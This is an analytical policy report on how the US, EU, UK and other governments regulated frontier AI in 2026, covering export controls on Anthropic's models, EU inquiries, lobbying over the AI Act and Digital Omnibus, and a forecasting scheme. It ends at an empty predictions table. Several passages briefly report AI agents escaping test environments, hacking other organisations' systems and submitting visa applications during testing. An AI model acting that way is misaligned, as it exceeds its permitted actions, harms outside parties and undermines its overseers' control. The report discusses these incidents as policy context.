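Conner (2026) calls the American response a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Companies need the government's approval in practice, even though no law requires it. The administration put this system together between June and August without new legislation.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June dealt mostly with cyber defence, apart from voluntary testing. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

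Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with extra safeguards, and Anthropic had just released it to the public. The department cited reports that people could get around the safeguards, and it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including employees of American companies. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone.

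Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position.

On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies. All of them were American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July.

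OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but at first limited it to a small group of "trusted partners" at the government's request, not under an order. Officials approved customers one at a time, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

In early August, officials reportedly finished the testing framework that the June order called for, but they did not publish it. Only participating companies can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

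Conner makes a fuller case against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group. Conner argues that no developer could treat a government request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, however, so officials may also have wanted to punish the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make punishment less likely as the main motive, although OpenAI was treated more gently.

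### The EU's inquiries

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the American export directive took that access away within days.

The European Commission could not enforce its own rules on such models until 2 August. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models, Euronews reported. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

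It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these accidents. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research and testing applies. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks another organisation is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and hacking outsiders was not the purpose of these tests, so the exemption may still apply. The Commission could rely instead on Article 55, which also covers risks from a model's development. Its case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the accident happened.

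If the companies win this argument, the EU will have strict duties for models on the market but very little control over the tests in which these accidents happened. The EU would look less strict in practice than its written rules suggest, although its officials might be just as worried as before.

### Britain and the other governments

Britain had some of the best evidence but imposed almost no requirements. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and published what it found. After the December results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This advice was for organisations that might be attacked, and AI developers had no new duties.

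In October, AISI reported new security measures for its own tests and set out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed. Germany began planning an AI security institute. Its National Security Council seems to have been concerned mainly with the effects of advanced models on German cybersecurity, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

Martin reports that China's top intelligence official voiced concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes. But China's new safety framework is voluntary, and the April guideline on expert reviews probably came too early to be a response to Mythos.

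The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, also warned about frontier AI. Japanese and Indian authorities belong to the board, so the warning reached countries with no leading AI developer, but the board cannot make binding rules.

| Government | Main response after April | New obligations for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing, export directive, staged release of GPT-5.6 | An order to Anthropic that lasted less than three weeks; the rest officially voluntary |
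| EU | Questions to two developers, planned investigations | None, but the Commission began to enforce duties adopted in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Published tests, public warnings, security advice | None |
| Germany | Plans for an AI security institute | None beyond EU law |
| China | Official warnings, voluntary framework | None specific to frontier models |
| Japan and India | Took part in the Financial Stability Board | None specific to frontier models |

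### More scrutiny, few new rules

Most of these governments moved towards closer scrutiny of frontier models, but very few wrote stricter rules. The EU's rules in force on catastrophic misuse were stricter than the US federal government's before April, and they still were in December. Illinois signed its frontier AI law in July, but based it on a template that predates Mythos.

The American federal government acted fastest. It issued the June order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the export directive 66 days after the announcement. The EU took about six months to question developers, though the Commission lacked enforcement powers for nearly four of those months.

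Speed matters a great deal if the danger is growing quickly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a business reaction according to which AISI thought AI's offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. If that pace lasted for two years, capabilities would grow by a factor of

$$2^{24/4} = 2^6 = 64$$

The EU took slightly more than two years to go from adopting its duties for these models to enforcing them. A government that honestly weighed risks and costs might therefore prefer a clumsy power it could use immediately to a better law it could not enforce for two years. So officials' use of whatever power they have does not show that they are ignoring the evidence.

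### Evidence, advantage or available powers

The initial decision to impose export controls is fairly consistent with a response to evidence. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's public release, after reports that its safeguards could fail. Mythos Preview had gone only to a limited group of partners, so Fable 5's wider release increased the danger.

Later decisions matched measured ability less closely. In June, the government limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt on AISI's hardest network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt, and it went on sale in November. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", and AISI's results support that rating. If only measured ability mattered, Astra should have faced tighter controls than Sol.

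The difference may be justified. The public version has safeguards that AISI switched off, and defenders had months to fix their software. Officials may also have reviewed the model in private and been satisfied. But because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check any of this. The government also has not explained what new evidence, if any, led it to lift the controls on Anthropic's models.

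The desire to protect a national advantage could explain who got access. Hospitals in London and Chicago may run the same software with the same flaws, but on 26 June only American organisations could use Mythos 5 to look for those flaws. Chatham House says Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that uses a model this way has an obvious reason to keep it from other states.

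Commercial advantage is a much weaker explanation. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that the American limits could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A government that mainly wanted to help its AI industry would have been unlikely to give a leading company 90 minutes to cut off its foreign customers.

The controls could also delay attackers for only a limited time. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that open models might take longer to match a jump as large as the one Mythos made. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders everywhere can use it to fix their systems. The June ban shut out foreign defenders along with foreign attackers, which wasted part of the delay.

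Each government's legal powers best explain the form of its response. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an order under those rules would treat people differently by nationality, whatever its purpose. The Commission sent its questions only after its enforcement powers had begun. Britain, which had no law on frontier models, gave advice. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that even the June order continued the Trump administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

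The legal powers governments had cannot explain everything, however. The Commerce Department could have approved British or Japanese organisations on 26 June, since it approved foreign users a few days later. Britain's government could have proposed a law at any time after April, and it normally has the majority to pass one, though eight months may be too short for that. If Britain still has no such law after two or three more years of similar warnings, the lack of legal powers will be a poor excuse.

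The role of public fear is difficult to judge from these events. The EU opened its inquiries after accidents that are easy to picture, as the public-fear explanation predicts, but also after its enforcement powers took effect. The American controls came before the summer's accidents and after a mostly technical warning, which counts somewhat against public fear as the main cause, although Mythos had already received plenty of attention.

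### Who gets to see the evidence

The governments did not have the same evidence, although all of these comparisons assume they did. A government that hosts the leading developers can often see models before release, and its agencies may hear about unpublished dangers. It may act differently because it knows more, and we could easily mistake this for a difference in caution or in industry influence.

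Suppose two governments both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model can break into well-defended banks. The host government tests it. A dangerous model would pass the test 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the host should raise its estimate to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

or 32 per cent. The other government sees only a vague company announcement, which would be 1.5 times as likely if the model were dangerous. Its estimate rises to about 7 per cent. If a strict rule is worthwhile above 20 per cent, the host should adopt it and the other government should not, even if their costs and values are identical.

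Better access can also make the host government more lenient. If the model fails the test, the host's estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent, while the other government's estimate may still be 7 per cent after it reads the same announcement. If a less burdensome rule were worthwhile at estimates above 5 per cent, only the government with less information would adopt it.

Comparing Britain and the United States partly avoids this problem. Both governments tested frontier models and jointly tested a Chinese model, and both belong to the alliance that issued the June warning. In the spring, their assessments were probably about as close as two governments' can be. They still responded very differently, so unequal access cannot be the whole explanation.

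That comparison became less useful during the year. Britain depends on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future. Conner adds that nobody outside the secret American framework knows whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

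Some of this secrecy is deliberate and may be sensible. Thurnherr (2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with their counterparts abroad, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A detailed report on a dangerous ability could help an ally defend itself, but also help an attacker who obtained it.

Access to AI models is also uneven between the United States and China. Chinese companies publish several of their best models, so American and British officials can test them freely. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese officials have to rely mostly on what others publish about them or on what they can learn from public versions.

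Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The National Security Agency then asked them to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings.

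Keeping the details from criminals may well be right, but it also leaves some governments to decide how urgently to protect their banks without knowing what the models found. If a financial regulator in Tokyo or Delhi does nothing, it may have judged the danger to be small or may have been told too little to judge it.

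## AI rules that changed after lobbying and economic pressure

In 2026 the evidence of danger grew quickly while most written rules stayed the same. Governments have also loosened some AI rules, or tried to, although nobody had shown that the danger was smaller. Assessed risk alone cannot explain this. But an honest government might loosen a rule because it cost more than expected, so the reasons for each change matter as well as the timing.

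Lobbying just before a change is weak evidence that the lobbying caused it, because companies lobby on almost every important bill. Suppose they lobby hard on 90 per cent of the bills they manage to change and on 80 per cent of the bills they fail to change. If we start out thinking there is an even chance that companies changed a particular bill, learning that they lobbied hard should raise our estimate only to

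$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The evidence of company influence is stronger when a government adopts the company's own argument. If this happens with 40 per cent of the bills that companies change and 10 per cent of the others, it should raise our estimate of the chance that the company changed the bill from 50 to 80 per cent. Even then, the government may have adopted the argument because it was right.

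### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, but paid little attention to the models behind them. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted to regulate the models too. In March 2023, its two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that members of the Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year.

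By June the Parliament had settled on lighter duties for developers of "foundation models", the general-purpose models that other products run on. Developers would have to show the authorities what risks their models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Lobbying may have contributed to this retreat, but Axel Voss, a conservative member, had also reasonably objected that the March proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk.

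The Parliament then had to negotiate with the EU's member governments, and France had a new company to protect, Mistral AI, which started in spring 2023 with about 20 employees and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers. While in office in 2022, O had called for more regulation, even if that made European rules differ from American ones. In 2023 he wrote that the duties the Parliament proposed would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise a letter of protest from 150 companies.

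In Germany, the AI company Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI models rather than the models themselves, and the German government took up the same argument. In France, the founder of another AI company, Dust, had dinner with President Macron. The founder later wrote that he had said something one week and the top of the French state had made an announcement based on it the next.

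In the autumn, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The two sides reached a deal in December that would impose some transparency duties on all general-purpose models, but stricter risk duties only on those above a computing threshold. GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable", and the head of Aleph Alpha was also satisfied.

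The companies did not get everything they wanted. Google had asked the negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models, but the final AI Act includes one. The Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models are stricter than those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but weaker than those in the Parliament's position of June 2023, which was never law.

The governments gave competitiveness as their reason. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. None of the arguments that Corporate Europe Observatory records was a new estimate of the danger. For example, the claim that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than models is about where to intervene, not how much harm the models could do.

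A government that weighed risks honestly could still have supported the threshold, because the largest models were the most capable and a company with 20 employees would find detailed safety paperwork much harder than Google would. France and Germany could also count a future European AI industry as a national benefit.

That benefit now looks smaller than they hoped. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. By January 2025, well-funded startups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only serious contender, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025).

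Lancieri and colleagues describe Mistral's influence as partial regulatory capture. This may go too far, because nobody has shown that the final threshold was worse for Europe as a whole. The claim that Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced the law is much easier to defend. They had unusual access to ministers, the German government repeated Aleph Alpha's argument, and the final law spared both companies the heaviest duties.

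Corporate Europe Observatory found that of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Industry therefore had more opportunities to make its case, but meeting counts don't measure whether it persuaded officials.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI is better documented. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission in July 2025 for a two-year pause in some of the AI Act's duties, mentioning both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included Mistral, Airbus and ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

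The Commission refused the next day, when its spokesperson said, "There is no pause," as quoted in Zawya's *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. It proposed a delay four and a half months later.

The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

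The European Union attributed the delay to a lack of national authorities and of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. These shortages were real. According to the University of Turku's comparison, the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish before late 2026, after the first duties were due to begin. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the same shortages. The Commission had also said in June 2025, before the chief executives' letter, that it was open to a delay if the tools for compliance were not ready.

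The standards were late, but the Commission could have avoided a delay by writing its own interim specifications. Industry may also have played some part in the lateness, because companies help write the standards. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies often lead the process because they can pay for full-time staff. There is no evidence that they slowed it down on purpose.

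The Commission did estimate what the delay would save. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) starts from maximum compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It assumes that these costs would be 34 per cent higher without standards. In millions of euros, the delay would therefore save between

$$0.34 \times (100 + 100) = 68 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.34 \times (500 + 100) = 204$$

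a year.

The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question about costs, 20 per cent expected a rise of more than 80 per cent, 13.33 per cent a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent gave no figure. The survey had only 44 responses, so these percentages mean that either 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

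We can reproduce the Commission's average by using 80 per cent for the first group, using the midpoints for the next two and counting the companies that gave no figure as zero:

$$0.20 \times 80 + 0.1333 \times 65 + 0.2667 \times 35 \approx 34$$

Without the companies that gave no figure, the average is about 57 per cent. But companies that want a delay have a reason to report high costs. The true saving could be well above or below the official estimate.

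The Commission gave no comparable figure for the harm that the duties would have prevented. Starting the duties on time without standards would have cost companies between €268 million and €804 million a year, using the Commission's maximum figures. A year's delay was worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less harm than that, or roughly €0.60 to €1.80 for each of the EU's 450 million people. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants could plausibly do more harm than that.

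The Commission accepted that a delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights and called this proportionate. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because, according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. But starting on time, with interim specifications, was an obvious alternative to a delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as simplistic and one-sided.

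The assessment may be missing because the Commission often rushes proposals, rather than because it gave AI companies special treatment. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman criticised how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals on sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling (*Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, 2025).

Nine civil society groups called the law a rollback in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the Commission's proposals for AI and data protection to demands from large technology companies. Matches between proposals and lobbying demands are better evidence of influence than meeting counts, but they cannot settle whether lobbying caused the delay, because anyone worried about the missing standards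 would also have asked for one.

The companies also lost some arguments. The EU did not delay its duties for general-purpose models, and it delayed those for uses such as hiring by 16 months rather than two years. Lawmakers kept a weaker version of companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and a simplified form of a registration duty, both of which the Commission had wanted to end.

The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on AI tools that make sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers added it, citing the spread of "nudification" apps and the severe harm to victims. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, European and British regulators were investigating sexual deepfakes at the time, including some from Grok, the chatbot on X.

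The ban makes it hard to attribute the whole law to industry pressure. Lawmakers acted at once on a hazard that anyone could picture, but postponed duties for hazards that victims seldom notice, such as biased hiring systems. That choice fits the view that public fear drives rules. It is also consistent with lawmakers following the evidence, since the images were already harming many people and most companies could obey the ban cheaply.

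### The attempt to override state laws

In the United States, the pressure to loosen AI rules came largely from the federal government, and state rules mostly survived. In 2025, a Republican budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered "onerous". It also threatened to attach conditions to some federal funding. But it exempted child safety, and state laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise (ZwillGen, *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025).

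The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 but had not filed a lawsuit by March, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law, and the task force intervened in the case, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. Baker Botts notes that Colorado's law was the only one the executive order named.

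According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the administration said it acted because a "patchwork" of state laws holds back innovation, especially at startups. It did not claim that AI had become less dangerous.

A patchwork of state AI laws can be very costly. Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025. If 40 states each required a separate audit costing $100,000 a year, a company operating in all of them would pay $4 million a year, which a startup might not be able to afford. One national audit would give almost the same protection for a fortieth of the cost.

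This argument is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which can affect many ordinary businesses. It is much weaker for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws share a template and their main duties apply only to very large developers.

The administration's own plan also undermines the argument that conflicting rules are the main problem. A national standard as strict as the state laws would solve that problem, but the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would remove many rules without replacing them. It would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models and from making developers liable when other people misuse them, and it advises against creating a new federal regulator. According to the University of Turku's comparison, the framework closely matches what the large AI companies want. The framework also presents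 light regulation as a way to keep America ahead in AI, so rivalry with China may have mattered as much as lobbying.

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Illinois adopted its frontier law almost seven months after the executive order. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reported that none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

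The Senate vote fits poorly with the idea that small, well-organised groups usually win. AI companies had a lot at stake, but senators voted almost unanimously against them. One possible explanation is that states are also well organised, and their officials did not want to lose power to the federal government. Senators may have been defending the states' authority rather than acting on a view about how dangerous AI is.

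### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. No federal law on frontier AI existed before or after the leak, so this case shows what Anthropic wanted rather than how a rule changed.

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

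Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September, so the company was not arguing that AI had become safer. There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since a judge might have asked for better evidence before allowing the Commerce Department's 90-minute order in June. But a developer that only wanted to avoid regulation would ask for the same protection. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might have good reason to block a model but be unable to prove that the danger was imminent.

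In November, Amodei outlined a plan that included evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Within two months, Anthropic's critics had accused it both of wanting too little regulation and of using regulation for its own benefit. A company could have selfish reasons to support either weak or strict rules, for example if strict rules would hurt its competitors more. Testing these accusations would require estimates of what each proposal would cost Anthropic and its rivals, and nobody seems to have published any.

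### What the money bought

The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports these figures, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compiled from the EU's transparency register. They cover all digital policy, so we cannot tell how much of the increase was spent on AI. Higher spending may also be a response to stricter rules rather than a cause of looser ones, because companies spend more when they have more to lose.

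The AI industry lost more clearly in the American elections of November 2026, when its campaign groups did poorly and groups that support AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and many candidates would have won or lost regardless of what these groups spent. The results therefore do not show that the groups' spending has no effect, or that voters rewarded candidates for their views on AI safety.

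The industry also lost nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution rather than dangerous AI models. These votes may still affect AI policy if politicians conclude that opposing technology companies is popular.

### Which cases are strongest

| Case | Change in binding rules | Evidence that the risk was lower | Main alternative to industry influence |
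|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models in the EU | Final law weaker than the Parliament's draft | None cited | Duties would burden small developers most |
| High-risk duties in the EU | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | None cited | Late standards raised costs |
| American state AI laws | No override by Congress | None cited | Conflicting laws are expensive |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None | None cited | A court could prevent arbitrary decisions |

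The Mistral campaign is the best evidence of industry influence, because government positions followed the companies' arguments and the companies were happy with the result. But most of the detailed account comes from a group that opposes corporate lobbying, which has little reason to look for cases where officials rejected the companies' arguments.

The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence that rules can change when the assessed risk does not. Lawmakers postponed binding duties mainly because of costs, and said so. The Omnibus is weaker evidence of industry influence, because the standards were late. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, but the final law has fixed dates, so companies keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are ready, it will no longer be able to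 cite late standards as a reason.

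## What the explanations predict for future AI rules

After a government adopts a rule, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. Forecasting is harder because the forecaster has to say, before the government decides, which influence will be strongest.

### Four inputs

For a given hazard and jurisdiction, a forecaster can start by recording four things.

| Input | Effect on the rule | Explanation it comes from |
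|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the harm | More exposure makes the rule stricter | Governments weigh risks and costs |
| Compliance cost to domestic firms, including any lead they would lose to rivals | A higher cost makes the rule looser | Weighing of costs, industry interests and national rivalry |
| A vivid event in the past year | Action comes sooner | Public fear |
| An existing legal power that officials can use quickly | Action comes sooner, in whatever form the power allows | Legal institutions |

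The first two inputs suggest whether a lasting rule is likely, and the other two suggest when the government will act. This gives three forecasts:

- If exposure is high and the cost is low, expect a lasting rule, and expect it sooner after a vivid event.
- If exposure and cost are both high, expect no new rule. The exception is when there has been a vivid event and officials have a power they can use quickly, which should produce a temporary measure.
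- If exposure is low, expect at most a temporary measure after a vivid event.

Two incidents in 2026 show why the event and the legal power need separate entries. In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill had not become law by early December. In the autumn, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the first formal action by the White House's AI task force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force did not have to wait for Congress, and its directive makes reporting security incidents mandatory, according to the news summary site AiSeek (*Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules*, 2026). The penalties are unclear, so it is hard to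 say how binding the directive is.

### Five jurisdictions on frontier AI

The classification of states as pushers, draggers, intermediates and bystanders uses only the first two inputs. The table applies it to frontier AI, with Singapore as the example of a country with no frontier developer. The placements are this report's own.

| Jurisdiction | Vulnerability | Cost | Class | Judgment that would change the class |
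|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Intermediate | Dragger, if early access to the best models lets Americans repair their systems first |
| China | High | High | Intermediate | Dragger, if its leaders think they can control how people use AI at home |
| EU | High | Low | Pusher | Intermediate, if it counts the AI companies it hopes to have |
| United Kingdom | High | Low | Pusher | Intermediate, if it counts investment by foreign developers |
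| Singapore | High | Low | Pusher | Intermediate, if strict rules would drive away foreign AI companies |

These alternative judgments are all reasonable. For instance, American organisations briefly had exclusive access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, which may have made the United States a little less vulnerable than its allies. France and Germany clearly considered their future industry when they resisted rules on foundation models in 2023.

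All five jurisdictions have high vulnerability, so they differ only in cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta originally judged each country relative to the others facing the same problem. By that method, some countries would have to count as having low vulnerability even if an AI-assisted attack could cripple any of them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest a fixed cut-off instead, based on many different problems, but this would require comparable figures for AI, which nobody has.

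The EU, the United States and China behave roughly as the table suggests, but Britain and Singapore do not. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and governs it mostly through voluntary guidance. This mismatch may count less against the classification than it seems to, because the classification predicts what countries will ask for in international talks. A small country's own law would have little effect on developers abroad, so such a country could reasonably regulate little at home and still want strict rules for everyone.

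### Testing the procedure on known rules

The next table applies the procedure to six cases from the earlier comparisons.

| Case | Exposure | Cost | Vivid event | Quick power | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, tools for sexual deepfakes, 2026 | High | Low | Yes | No | Lasting rule | Lasting rule |
| California, frontier models, 2025 | High | Low | No | No | Lasting rule | Lasting rule |
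| EU, hiring software, 2024 | High | High | No | No | No rule | Lasting rule, later postponed |
| US federal government, frontier models, June 2026 | High | High | Yes | Yes | Temporary measure | Order lifted after 18 days |
| China, frontier models, 2026 | High | High | No | Yes | No rule | Voluntary guidance |
| United Kingdom, frontier models, 2026 | High | Low | Yes | No | Lasting rule | No rule so far |

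The procedure forecasts four of the six cases correctly, but this is very weak evidence for it. The forecast of a temporary measure should not count in its favor, since the procedure includes it because of what the United States did in June. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, the Commission's maximum figures for the cost of the EU's high-risk duties come to only about €1 per person a year, and if we call that low, the forecast for hiring software becomes correct.

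Britain's case has the same four inputs as the EU's deepfake case but the opposite result, so no procedure that uses only these inputs could predict both correctly. Adding a fifth input, whether another jurisdiction's rules already bind the same developers, would explain why Britain has not acted but would make the forecast for California wrong, because the EU had already adopted its duties for frontier developers when California passed its law.

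Even without Britain, many procedures fit. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, and a procedure has to forecast "rule" or "no rule" for each, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible procedures. The other five cases settle the forecast for five combinations. The number of procedures that fit all five perfectly is therefore

$$2^{16-5} = 2^{11} = 2{,}048$$

and these disagree with one another about the other 11 combinations. Only new cases can tell them apart.

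### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill, led by the Democrat Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
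| MONITOR Act | Senate bill that the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December by two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The sponsors will then have to start again, but with Democrats in control of both houses.

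Public fear and assessed risk both favour a law. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE AI, argued for it by pointing out that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

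Congress's record suggests the opposite. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

State laws may be the hardest point to settle. The first version of FRONTIER, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, although he and Trahan are still talking. A September draft by Senate negotiators would let the federal government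 block unsafe models and would also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bipartisan deal may need a similar trade, in which companies get one uniform rule and safety advocates get a federal power to stop a release.

### Eight predictions

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgment. They start from the four inputs and then allow for the details of each case.

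| Prediction | Probability | Result that would count against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
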